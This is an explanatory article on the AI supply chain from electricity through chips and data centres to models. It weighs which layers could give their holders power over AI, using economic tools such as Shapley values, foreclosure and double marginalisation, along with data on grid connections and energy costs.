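# Energy, chips and models: which layers of the AI supply chain give control over AI

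## The layered picture of AI and the argument built on it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots depend on a chain that runs from power plants through specialised chips and data centres to trained models and the products people use. Business leaders, economists and policy writers often draw this chain as a stack, with electricity at the bottom. Some also argue that whoever holds a scarce part of the stack controls everything above it. This argument needs premises of its own, because the stack only describes how companies produce AI.

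### What happens when a model answers a question

Suppose someone types a 100-word question into a chatbot on a phone. The chatbot is an application, the program through which a person uses a model. It sends the text over the internet to a data centre, a building full of computers with heavy power and cooling equipment. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the route inside Google. Supporting models classify and route the question, and the building's network passes it to an AI computer, which is an ordinary host machine with one or more trays of accelerators.

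An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. *GAUSS* (2026), a technical paper on running language models, describes such chips as thousands of arithmetic lanes that apply the same instruction to many numbers at once, with a bank of fast memory that supplies them with data. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia sells most of those. Google designs its own type of accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU).

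The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that the developer adjusts during training. Meta's older Llama 3 70B model has 70 billion weights. They fill 140 gigabytes of memory (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*). The largest current models need far more memory than any single chip has, so operators must link many chips together.

*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes two phases in producing the answer. In the first, "prefill", the accelerators process the whole question in one parallel pass. In the second, "decode", they produce the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, running the full model once for every new token. Each run requires fetching the weights from memory again. For Llama 3 70B, a 200-token answer would require moving 28,000 gigabytes of weights if the server handled that answer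 alone. Operators avoid most of this by serving many people at once, because the whole batch can use the weights from a single fetch. But the accelerators also store interim results for each conversation, and conversations cannot share these. Patel and Singh conclude that memory limits these chips more than arithmetic does. Memory traffic also dominates their energy use, since one fetch from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for a calculation on the chip.

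A single answer uses little electricity. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an overview for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that replying to a 100-word message takes around 100 trillion calculations and 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That is less than a microwave uses in ten seconds. Elsworth and colleagues left development out and measured 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025. Active accelerator chips used 58% of that energy, the host machine's processor and memory 25%, machines on standby for surges in demand 10%, and cooling and other overhead 8%. Ostrovsky puts the chips' share of an AI data centre's power lower, at under half. Longer jobs use far more electricity. *The real energy use of agentic AI* (Skeptical Science, 2026) estimates about 150 watt-hours per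 prompt for a coding agent, a model that works through a programming task in many steps. That is roughly 600 times the energy of a median chat prompt.

Almost all of this electricity ends up as heat. In modern data centres, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the server racks, absorbs the heat and passes it to water, which releases it outdoors. According to Ostrovsky, the world's AI computing drew tens of gigawatts in total by mid-2026, comparable to the peak demand of New York state.

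None of it can start until a developer has trained the model. Training a leading model now takes around 10²⁶ calculations on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Ostrovsky adds that companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run.

### Layers, upstream and chokepoints

A *layer* is one step in producing AI, with its own suppliers and buyers. Electricity, chips and models are all layers. *Compute* is the computing capacity available for training and running models, and it requires chips, buildings and electricity.

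In *Artificial Intelligence*, an economic study of who supplies each step of the chain, Akimitsu (2026) calls the supplier of an input *upstream* of the firm that buys it. The buyer is *downstream*, closer to the product's final user. Drawings of the stack put the raw inputs at the bottom, so moving down the drawing means moving upstream.

A *chokepoint* is a step that users cannot bypass and that only one or a few suppliers control. Printing the finest patterns on chips is a chokepoint because only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that do it. Electricity is just as necessary, but it is not a chokepoint because many companies generate it.

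### Huang's five layers

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, published a widely quoted version of the stack on the company's blog on 10 March 2026. Huang (2026), in *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, divides the industry as follows, from the bottom up:

- **Energy**: the electricity that computing consumes as it happens.
- **Chips**: processors that turn electricity into computation, with their memory and the links between them.
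- **Infrastructure**: land, power delivery, cooling, construction, networking, and the systems that make tens of thousands of processors work as one machine.
- **Models**: language models, and also models for biology, chemistry, physics, finance and medicine.
- **Applications**: products such as legal assistants, drug discovery platforms and self-driving cars. Huang places the creation of economic value here.

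Huang calls energy "the binding constraint on how much intelligence the system can produce." A binding constraint is the input in shortest supply, so more of it would raise output, while more of the other inputs would not. One week later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), the interviewer asked whether power or chip manufacturing was the real limit that year, and suggested it was chips. Huang replied that it was "probably close on everything" and that nothing in the chain could double. If so, extra electricity alone would not have produced much extra AI in 2026. Huang also said he wished most for faster delivery of land, power and buildings, so the two statements do not completely conflict, but the essay's claim is simpler and stronger.

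It is also the version that suits a chip seller. In the same interview Huang put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $50 to 60 billion, including $15 to 17 billion for land, power and the building. Most of the rest goes on the kind of equipment Nvidia sells. If electricity is the limit, a buyer should want the chip with the most output per watt, which is how Nvidia presents its own chips.

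Huang's essay describes an industry and contains no theory of power. His main point is that every successful application draws on all the layers beneath it, down to the power plant, and that trillions of dollars of construction must follow. This is a claim about demand, which passes upstream from users to suppliers. An argument about control would have to show that a supplier's decision changes what people downstream can do, and Huang does not discuss who could withhold a layer from whom.

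### Shorter and longer lists

Some writers use a shorter version with three layers (energy, compute and models). It combines Huang's chips and infrastructure into compute, and either drops applications or counts them with models. In the Washington Examiner's *AI is redefining national power and sovereignty* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye names a "strategic trinity" of energy, compute and algorithms, then expands it within a paragraph to energy, hardware, data, models and talent. Autonomous Intelligence's *the ai stack who controls intelligence*, an unsigned newsletter, traces the chain from energy through compute to "intelligence" and argues that this stack determines who controls the result.

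Other writers divide the supply chain differently. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists compute, data and models as the three conventional layers and adds energy beneath them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) puts power supply and data centres in a single infrastructure layer. Akimitsu places the minerals needed for power equipment and chips below electricity. Huang has also varied his own division. At Davos in January 2026, he grouped chips with computing infrastructure and made cloud data centres a separate layer, according to NVIDIA's *'Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History'* (2026).

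These choices affect any conclusion about power. "Compute" covers the firms that design chips, manufacture them, own data centres and rent time in those data centres. The three-layer version is easy to remember, but it groups these different holders together, which makes it look as if one party could control the whole layer.

### The argument in steps

The case for control through scarce layers needs five steps. Its proponents seldom write them all out.

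1. **Each layer is necessary.** Nobody can run a model without electricity and chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that serving a leading model to large numbers of people takes thousands of accelerators in specialised data centres. They also note that some specialised systems perform impressively with far less. The section on models tests whether users really need the top layer from any particular company, and the section on rival accounts asks whether the list leaves out inputs that matter as much.

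2. **Its supply is scarce and slow to expand.** The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, reports a scramble for electricity, grid connections, chips and capital. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) expects a shortage of the fast memory that accelerators use to last until at least the end of 2027. Akimitsu cites a wait of about five years for a typical new American power plant to connect to the grid. On the other side, Ostrovsky points to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. The sections on electricity, accelerator chips and data centres take up this step for each layer in turn.

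3. **Few parties hold it.** The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC performs about 90% of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working accelerator, by Akimitsu's figures. Other layers have many suppliers. The section on measuring concentration compares them on one scale.

4. **The holders can exclude others.** Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues point out that whoever possesses one can keep others off it, in the crudest case by unplugging it. Data, algorithms and trained models copy at almost no cost once someone has published them. The section on electricity asks who can actually withhold power, and the section on governments examines states that cut off supplies they do not own.

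5. **Therefore the holders control AI.** Akimitsu comes close to this, reasoning that control of an input nobody else can supply amounts to control of whatever requires it. The section on how a shortage gives power over other layers tests the inference itself. The section on control over people asks whether control of AI, once someone has it, would bring political power with it.

The same layer has to satisfy all of the first four steps. Electricity is necessary, memory is scarce and lithography machines have a single supplier, but these properties belong to different layers and are easily mistaken for properties of one. Electricity easily passes the first step and may pass the second, but it does badly on the third.

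The argument faces a further difficulty if several layers pass the test for control. ASML, TSMC and the owners of the largest data centres could each halt or slow the production of leading AI systems. This gives each of them something like a veto, but when several parties hold vetoes, none can determine the outcome alone.

### Power to charge, to deny and to direct

"Control" in the fifth step can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

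The *power to charge* is the ability to take profit from those who depend on a layer. In September 2026 Huang told the podcast host Ezra Klein that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to build and rents for $40 to 50 billion a year (reported by Dong Jing in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn). At those prices the rent would equal the construction cost in 12 to 15 months, before running costs. Huang has reason to quote a high figure because he has equipment to sell, but even half that rent would be a very high return.

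The *power to deny* is the ability to cut users off. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips require. It placed gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu uses the case to distinguish denial from charging. When the price of an input rises, the cost of the finished product rises in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add 0.1%. But a manufacturer that cannot get gallium cannot make the chip at any price. The same pattern applies, in a milder form, to electricity. Ostrovsky notes that energy costs little compared with hardware, so companies that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. A long wait for a grid connection hurts them far more than a higher bill.

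The *power to direct* is the ability to decide what the AI does. A developer exercises it during training, when its staff demonstrate how to do a task and grade the model's attempts. If they train a chatbot to refuse certain requests, it refuses them for every user. The utility that powers the data centre has no comparable influence, because it supplies the same electricity whatever the model answers.

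An upstream supplier can still try to direct how AI is used by threatening to withhold supply. Dong reports that Huang also said Nvidia would never give its computing power to systems that leave humans out of their evaluation. To enforce such a condition, the seller would have to know what its customers run. Sastry and colleagues observe that locating a data centre does not reveal which models run in it, and that finding out would require the owner to monitor the machines and report on their use.

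## How a shortage at one layer gives power over the others

A data centre combines electricity and chips in nearly fixed proportions. Each chip draws a certain amount of power at full speed, and extra electricity cannot make up for a missing chip. Economists write this as

output = min(power / *a*, chips / *b*)

where *a* is the power that one unit of output takes, *b* is the number of chips it takes, and "min" means the smaller of the two results.

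Suppose a site has 1 gigawatt (GW) of power but only enough chips to use 0.8 GW. The chip supply limits its output, and 0.2 GW goes unused. More power would not raise output, but chips that draw another 0.2 GW would raise it by a quarter. After that, the site would need both more chips and more power to increase output further.

If a data center has more electricity than its chips can use, its owner would pay nothing for more electricity. The owner would pay almost as much for another chip as the chip could earn, because the power to run it is already there. The chip shortage lets chip sellers raise their prices. If chip factories later catch up with demand, electricity becomes the limit and power companies can charge more, even though nothing has changed at their own layer.

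The proportions are fixed only for equipment already in place. A newer chip that does more calculations per watt lowers *a*, so a company planning several years ahead can partly replace electricity with better chips.

### Price and availability

As the gallium case showed, a price rise hurts buyers in proportion to the input's share of the product's cost, while a cut-off can stop production whatever that share is. If one unit of the product costs *C* to make and uses a quantity *x* of an input priced at *p*, the input's cost share is θ = *px*/*C*. Akimitsu applies the standard result that the elasticity of unit cost with respect to the input's price equals θ, so a 1% rise in the price of an input with a 10% cost share raises the product's cost by 0.1%. For larger changes, if the quantity of each input per unit stays fixed, multiplying the input's price by *k* raises the product's cost by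 a fraction θ(*k* − 1).

A hypothetical product needs two inputs, one making up 0.01% of its cost and the other 10%. If the price of the first rises tenfold, the product's cost rises by 0.09% (0.01% × 9), which buyers would hardly notice. If the price of the second doubles, the product's cost rises by 10%, which they would certainly notice. But production stops if either input becomes unavailable.

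When an input makes up a small share of a product's cost, its seller also loses little by refusing to sell. The seller of the first input would give up $1 of revenue for every $10,000 worth of production it stopped. It could also raise its price a lot, since even a thousandfold increase would add only about 10% to the product's cost. If such an input stays cheap, some other supplier or substitute is probably holding the price down, or the seller has chosen not to use its position. Akimitsu counts the minerals in AI hardware among these small-share inputs. Electricity is a partial exception, because it is the largest single cost of running a model once the hardware is paid for.

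### Why being essential does not rank the layers

If AI production needs electricity, chips and models in fixed proportions, taking away all of any one of them stops production. AI's need for electricity is therefore no reason to think that energy suppliers have more power than chip suppliers.

The Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint gain, makes this easier to see. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1951. If participants arrive one at a time, each receives the amount their arrival adds to the joint gain, averaged over all possible orders of arrival.

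Suppose there is one supplier each of energy, chips and models, and together they can earn a gain of 1. If they join one at a time, the gain appears only when the last one joins. Each supplier is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1/3, regardless of its layer's position in the stack.

If there is a second energy supplier that can do the whole job just as well, there are 24 possible orders of arrival. An energy supplier completes the set only if it arrives third, after chips and models but before its rival, which happens in two orders. Each energy supplier therefore gets 2/24, or 1/12, so the two together get 1/6. Chips and models split the rest equally, with 5/12 each.

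| Suppliers | All energy suppliers together | Chips | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two energy suppliers, each able to power everything | 1/6 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| Ten energy suppliers, each able to power everything | about 1.5% | about 49% | about 49% |
| Two energy suppliers, each able to power only half the output | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A second supplier weakens the first only if the second has spare capacity. In the last row, which shows a shortage, each energy supplier can power only half the output, so neither can replace the other, and together they earn as much as a monopolist would.

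These shares are illustrative, not estimates of anyone's profits. Other rules would divide the gain differently. If the chip and model suppliers could make two interchangeable energy suppliers compete until the price fell to cost, the energy suppliers would get none of the gain. With a single supplier at each layer, hard bargaining could produce almost any split.

### Foreclosure

The holder of a scarce input may also use it to take over its customers' business. This is foreclosure, which Rey and Tirole's *A Primer on Foreclosure* (2006) defines as a dominant firm denying proper access to an essential good in order to extend its monopoly to a neighbouring market. They count an input as essential if its users cannot cheaply duplicate it. In 1912, the US Supreme Court ruled that a group of railways had broken antitrust law by shutting other lines out of a key bridge they owned across the Mississippi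 at St Louis. Foreclosure can also be partial, as when the owner charges some customers a very high price, makes its product incompatible with theirs, or favours a company it owns.

In the 1970s Robert Bork, Richard Posner and other scholars of the Chicago School doubted that a firm with a monopoly on an essential input had any reason to extend its monopoly to another layer. They argued that only one final product reaches consumers, so there is only one monopoly profit to earn. The input's owner can collect all of that profit through the input's price, and would lose money by refusing to sell to efficient customers.

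Rey and Tirole reply that the owner often cannot collect all of it, because it cannot credibly promise to limit its sales. In an invented example, a company makes a unique chip and sells it to two identical cloud firms, A and B. The profit on each chip is $100 minus $1 for every chip in use.

1. Total profit is highest at 50 chips, which earn $50 each, or $2,500 in all. The chipmaker offers each cloud firm 25 chips and asks $1,250 from each on top of its production costs.
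2. Once B has agreed, the chipmaker can secretly offer A more. The most profitable number for A is 37.5 chips. The profit per chip falls to $37.50, so A's chips now bring in $1,406, and the chipmaker and A can share the extra $156.
3. B's 25 chips now bring in only $938, although B paid $1,250 for that profit.
4. B expects this and refuses the original terms, and so does A. The chipmaker ends up selling about 67 chips, and total profit falls to $2,222. With ten cloud firms it would fall to $826.

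If the chipmaker buys A and stops supplying B, it gets the $2,500 back. In this account, foreclosure protects a monopoly the chipmaker already had in theory. A law that forces the chipmaker to offer every customer the same terms would also protect it, by ruling out the secret deal. Rey and Tirole therefore warn that non-discrimination rules can restore the monopoly power they are supposed to limit.

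A laboratory experiment by Martin and colleagues (2001), which Rey and Tirole describe, partly supports this theory. Total output stayed near the monopoly level when the supplier made public offers or owned one of its customers. When offers were secret, output was often higher and profit lower, but not always.

In the model, being upstream can weaken the chipmaker's power to charge high prices, because it has to sell through competing firms. If it instead rented data centres from A and B and sold directly to consumers, it could hold output at 50 and keep the full profit.

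*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) applies foreclosure theory to companies that sell access to a model and also offer their own applications. Such a company could foreclose rivals by giving their applications slower responses, shorter inputs or fewer features. It would gain the profit from users who switch to its own application, but lose the access fees of rivals that close down or move to another model. In Besanson's analysis, the quality gap between the company's applications and its rivals' grows when the company's applications are very profitable and when the model accounts for more of an application's quality. The gap shrinks when access fees are high or rivals can leave easily. The analysis assumes a single dominant provider, and Besanson accepts that software for switching between models would weaken the incentive. It identifies when foreclosure would be profitable but does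 not show that any company has done it.

### Several monopolists in one chain

If several layers each have a monopolist, each adds its own markup, and the combined price becomes high enough to hurt all of them. Economists call this double marginalisation and usually credit it to Spengler's *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (1950). In *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* (2022), Linnemer traces it to the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 analysed separate monopolists selling the copper and zinc used to make brass.

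Suppose an AI service sells 100 − *P* units at a price of $*P*, and production costs nothing. A single owner of all the layers would charge $50, sell 50 units and earn $2,500. If instead separate monopolists own energy, chips and models, and set their prices in that order, the energy firm charges $50 per unit, the chip firm adds $25 and the model firm adds $12.50. Consumers pay $87.50 per unit and buy only 12.5 units. The three firms together earn $1,094, less than half the single owner's profit.

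This happens because each firm ignores the sales that the other two lose when it raises its price. The energy firm earns the most here, but only because it sets its price first. If all three firms chose at the same time, each would charge $25 and earn $625. Linnemer shows that when firms choose at the same time, the distortion grows with the number of monopolists. Cournot concluded that a merger of such monopolists would help consumers as well as the firms, unlike a merger of competitors.

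AI companies have two reasons to own several layers, one that benefits the public and one that harms it. The OECD background note *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) observes that hyperscalers have begun to design their own accelerators and invest in model developers. This can improve coordination and remove double marginalisation, in which firms at successive layers each add a markup. It can also help a dominant firm shut out rivals, and the OECD adds that a firm may accept short-term losses if that leaves it with fewer competitors later.

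Firms can avoid the stacked margins without merging if the upstream seller charges a low price per unit and collects its profit through a fixed fee. But Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a monopolist that sells AI to other industries and find that its fixed access fees keep some firms out of the market, while its usage fees raise the costs of the firms that buy. The monopolist usually charges both, and if a regulator caps one, it collects more of its profit through the other.

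### Long contracts

A long contract can shift power from the owner of a layer to a customer. Once a supplier has promised its output for years at an agreed price, it cannot raise that price or threaten to sell elsewhere without breaking the contract. The customer's competitors may find nothing left to buy. Rey and Tirole cite the Channel Tunnel, whose owner signed a 65-year contract that gave all the tunnel's rail capacity to British Rail and the French railway SNCF. The European Commission asked the two companies to release 25% of their capacity to new entrants.

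AI companies now sign contracts of a similar size, though for shorter periods. The OECD lists a five-year, $300 billion computing deal between Oracle and OpenAI. In favor of such deals, it argues that a guaranteed buyer lets a supplier invest in capacity that would otherwise be too risky to build. A contract can therefore ease a shortage in the long run while making it worse for other buyers in the meantime.

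Customers may also find it hard to switch providers when a contract ends. According to the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026), switching can mean rewriting software tuned for particular hardware, retraining staff and paying to move data.

Some deals make it unclear who depends on whom. CoreWeave is a cloud company that runs Nvidia chips, and Nvidia has agreed to buy any cloud capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell. This makes Nvidia both its supplier and its customer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* treats the industry as a network for this reason, noting that "upstream" and "downstream" have no clear meaning when links between companies form a loop.

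### The time needed to build a substitute

A supplier's power to withhold a product lasts until the customer finds another source. If a manufacturer has six months of a material in stock and a new refinery takes five years to build, a cut-off can halt production for four and a half years. If a new source takes only four months, the stock lasts until then and the cut-off does little harm.

New capacity is slow to build at many steps of the AI supply chain. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* lists long development times among the features of the chip industry, along with inelastic supply, meaning that output rises little when prices rise. Akimitsu reports that mining usually starts at least ten years after a mineral deposit is found, and that building the mine takes four or five of those years.

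Investors may not fund even a substitute that could be ready quickly. A new refinery needs raw material and committed buyers, and the dominant producer can cut its price until the newcomer fails. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each gave up gallium production when cheaper Chinese material appeared. Gallium is not rare. It is a by-product of aluminium and zinc refining, and Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing plants could recover five times the current world output if they installed the equipment. China's hold on gallium depends instead on low prices and on the time others would need to respond. A government or large customer could weaken that hold by guaranteeing to buy from a new producer.

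A supplier that cuts off buyers also tends to weaken its power over them. A cut-off raises prices elsewhere, which makes new mines profitable and encourages users to use less. Manufacturers now use nearly 30% less rare earth per unit than in 2010, according to Akimitsu's figures. But such savings rarely remove the need for the material, so the supplier keeps some of its power.

### When a scarce layer gives little power

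A shortage gives the holders of a layer little power over the others in several situations:

- Many independent firms supply the layer. They all profit from the higher price, but none can cut a customer off, because the customer can outbid someone else for another firm's supply.
- Another input runs short first. Nobody will then pay extra for more of the first one, although a sole supplier could still stop production by withdrawing it completely.
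- Customers have a tolerable alternative. Rey and Tirole note that most bottlenecks compete with something inferior. If a second-best chip does 80% of the work, the seller of the best chip can charge a premium worth the missing 20% and no more. The OECD sees open-source models putting this kind of pressure on the prices of leading AI developers.
- The holder cannot afford to stop selling. A factory with high fixed costs and a few large customers loses heavily when it turns one away, and a customer that controls another essential input can retaliate.
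- The law requires the holder to supply. *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973) established such a duty for an American power company that had refused to serve others. But a duty to supply achieves little if the company can set any price it likes, and Rey and Tirole point out that competition authorities rarely have the staff or the cost data to work out a fair one.

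## Electricity: what it limits and who can withhold it

Many companies generate electricity, so a data centre owner who needs more can usually find a seller. Getting it to a particular site by a particular date is much harder, and can take longer than putting up the building.

### From the power plant to the rack

Gigawatts measure the power a site can draw at one moment, and terawatt-hours (TWh) measure the energy it uses over a year. One gigawatt drawn continuously for a year is 8.76 TWh.

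American power plants generated 4,430 TWh in 2025, up from 4,007 TWh in 2020, by Akimitsu's figures. High-voltage transmission lines carry this power across the country, and a new line can take four to eight years to build. When the lines are full, grid operators have to run expensive plants close to customers while cheaper ones farther away stand idle. Congestion and other grid inefficiencies cost the United States $11.5 billion in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026).

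A new power plant or data centre also needs a grid connection. The grid operator simulates how it would change power flows at peak demand, works out which equipment needs upgrading, and quotes a price. If an earlier applicant drops out, the operator may have to repeat the study for those behind it. In one extreme case, a repeat study raised a wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating. The median wait for a new power plant is now nearly five years, up from under 20 months in 2005.

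Data centres wait in a separate queue to connect to the grid. Data centres with a combined demand of 143.5 gigawatts were seeking connections in Texas in October 2025, although the state's main grid has never supplied more than 85.9 gigawatts at once. Many of these projects will never be built, because developers often apply before they have customers or apply in several places for the same project. Applicants have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests made to American grids since 2000. Speculative requests still slow down the serious ones, and S&P Global reports queues of six years or more in some key markets.

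At the site, transformers lower the voltage to a level the equipment can use. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from the New York University research institute NYU DRI, puts the wait for a transformer at four or five years, compared with 24 to 30 months before the AI boom. NYU DRI's numbers need some caution, because it also expects data centres worldwide to use more than 1,000 TWh this year, nearly double what the IEA's figures imply.

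The last step is the rack, a cabinet of AI computers about the size of a large refrigerator. The IEA expects the peak demand of one advanced rack to equal that of 65 households by 2027. A rack's load can swing by more than half within a second, so operators install batteries to smooth the demand. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) lists the main bottlenecks as gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and chip packaging. Cooling is not on the list, but it uses part of the capacity of the site's grid connection, so a more efficient cooling system leaves power for more chips.

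Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that building a very large data centre takes one to three years. A developer who orders everything on the same day may therefore finish the building long before getting a grid connection.

### Current demand and forecasts

Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50%. The IEA expects the total to reach 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. The forecast it published in 2025 was almost the same, at 945 TWh. Investment has risen sharply since then, but the agency thinks shortages of equipment and grid connections will hold back faster growth.

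The effect is much larger in the United States. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had estimated that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023. Its June 2026 update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), estimates 192 TWh, or 4.7%, for 2024 and forecasts 649 TWh, or 11.8%, for 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the American electricity research institute EPRI, gives a range of 9% to 17%. Fortune reports that data centres already accounted for half of the growth in American electricity demand in 2025 (Bove, 2026, *Half of all new electricity demand in the U.S. last year came*).

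The IEA and Berkeley forecasts are hard to reconcile. If both were right, the United States would account for about two-thirds of the world's data centre electricity use in 2030, although it has a little over 40% of the world's data centres today. Different methods may explain part of the discrepancy. Smith and colleagues count the chips that manufacturers expect to ship and calculate how much power they would draw. They do not model changes in how much power the grid can supply, so their forecast does not show whether the grid will be able to power those chips.

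### Electricity's share of the cost of AI

OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rents. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), it had 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. At an assumed electricity price of $60 per megawatt-hour, the power cost can be estimated as follows:

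1. Average capacity: (0.6 + 1.9) / 2 = 1.25 gigawatts.
2. Energy for the year: 1.25 gigawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 11 TWh, or 11 million megawatt-hours.
3. Cost: 11 million × $60 ≈ $0.66 billion.
4. Share of computing costs: $0.66 billion / $16 billion ≈ 4%.

This assumes the sites ran at full power all year, which probably overstates their use. Doubling the price of electricity would have raised OpenAI's computing costs by only about 4%.

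Delay in opening a site costs an AI developer far more than electricity does. OpenAI paid about $12.8 billion for each gigawatt of computing it used over the year, or $1.1 billion a month. A year's electricity for one gigawatt costs about $0.5 billion, so a developer that opens a one-gigawatt site a month early gains computing worth roughly two years of the site's electricity. Electricity limits how fast and where AI companies can expand much more than it limits what they can afford.

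### The case that power is the binding constraint

*The Rise of "Watt's Law" and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that "Power supply, not silicon, now sets the upper bound" on how quickly companies can add AI computing. The heads of Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI have made similar statements. All three would benefit from faster permits, but evidence from companies' accounts and from the grid also supports this view.

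The cloud company CoreWeave has customer orders worth $132.5 billion, but only about 1.7 of its 4.6 gigawatts of contracted power are live, according to *CoreWeave's $132.5B backlog waits on 2.9 GW of power* (Sean, 2026). Developers planned to open 12 gigawatts of data centres in the United States in 2026, and NYU DRI says nearly half of this capacity faces delay or cancellation, mainly for lack of power equipment.

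Grid operators also forecast shortages. The operator of the main Texas grid expects demand to exceed supply in the summer of 2028. PJM, the largest American grid, serves an area between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina. In 2025 it could not buy enough generating capacity to cover its projected demand. The cost of its capacity auction, which pays power plants to be available when needed, rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year. Works in Progress calculates that the cost would have been 63% lower if 30% of the renewable projects long stuck in PJM's queue had been able to connect.

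China added 355 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2023, compared with 29 in the United States, according to figures from the think tank Ember that the technology writer Azhar cites. Over the past decade, China has added more than three dozen nuclear reactors, while the United States has added three. CSIS argues that abundant power could partly make up for China's weaker chips, because a developer can link more of them together and accept the higher electricity use.

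Idle chips would be the most direct evidence that electricity limits AI, but the figures on them are weak. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were running. It gets that range by assuming that chips take three to six months to install, and nobody counted how many were waiting for electricity.

### The case against it

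Companies that badly want power can generate it themselves, as xAI did with gas turbines. Its Memphis data centre could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened in 2024, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of generation on the site. A third of planned American data centres would use on-site power, mostly from gas, according to research by the firm Cleanview cited in E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

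On-site gas also has limits. A site without a grid connection needs spare turbines for breakdowns and swings in demand, so it has to build 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses. Turbines are also scarce, after orders rose by 70% in 2025. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of American on-site gas projects in development or proposed, but developers have started clearing land or building on only about a fifth of the projects the IEA tracks by satellite. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas worldwide by 2030. That would still be a large addition, since the world's AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

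Data centres could also use the grid when it has power to spare. Operators build grids to meet peak demand, which lasts a few hours each year, and much of the equipment is otherwise idle. Ostrovsky reports that the American grid could free 76 gigawatts of capacity if data centres cut their annual energy use by 0.25%, the equivalent of about 22 hours of full shutdown, by partly shutting down at peak times. At OpenAI's 2025 costs, the lost computing would be worth about $32 million per gigawatt, which is little to pay for opening a month earlier. In one test that S&P Global describes, Nvidia's system for flexible power use cut consumption by 25% during grid stress without interrupting critical work. But Ostrovsky notes that the technical problems are significant, and that data centres would already do this if it were easy.

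Training a leading model could require 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than the roughly 7 gigawatts that the largest American power plant can generate. Companies could get around this limit by connecting several data centres with fibre-optic cable and training one model across all of them.

Electricity supply has not stopped AI data centres from growing so far. The capacity of the world's most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in the 18 months before the IEA's April 2026 report. The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that US projects move faster than those in most other countries, despite the state of the US grid.

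### Where power binds in late 2026

Power and chips are both in short supply, so neither is the only limit worldwide. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia has indicated its production of chips and systems could fall about $100 billion short of demand next year. At the data centre prices Huang has quoted, that much equipment would fill two to three gigawatts of data centre capacity. NYU DRI's estimate of delayed American capacity is nearly six gigawatts, although some of those projects might have failed anyway. Neither figure is precise enough to show which shortage is larger.

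Other signs of scarcity do not show whether chips or power is the constraint, because customers are short of working computers, which need both. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Amazon's chief executive says the company's cloud capacity for 2027 is largely sold out, according to DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims*.

Power is the tighter limit in places where data centres have crowded together, such as northern Virginia and Ireland. A developer with chips on order can often build elsewhere. EPRI sees new capacity appearing in states outside the traditional centres, which suggests that access to power and land now guides the choice of site. Gulf states offer energy and capital to attract the same developers. The economist Juan Arismendi-Zambrano, in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*,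 describes the problem as local bottlenecks more than a global lack of electricity.

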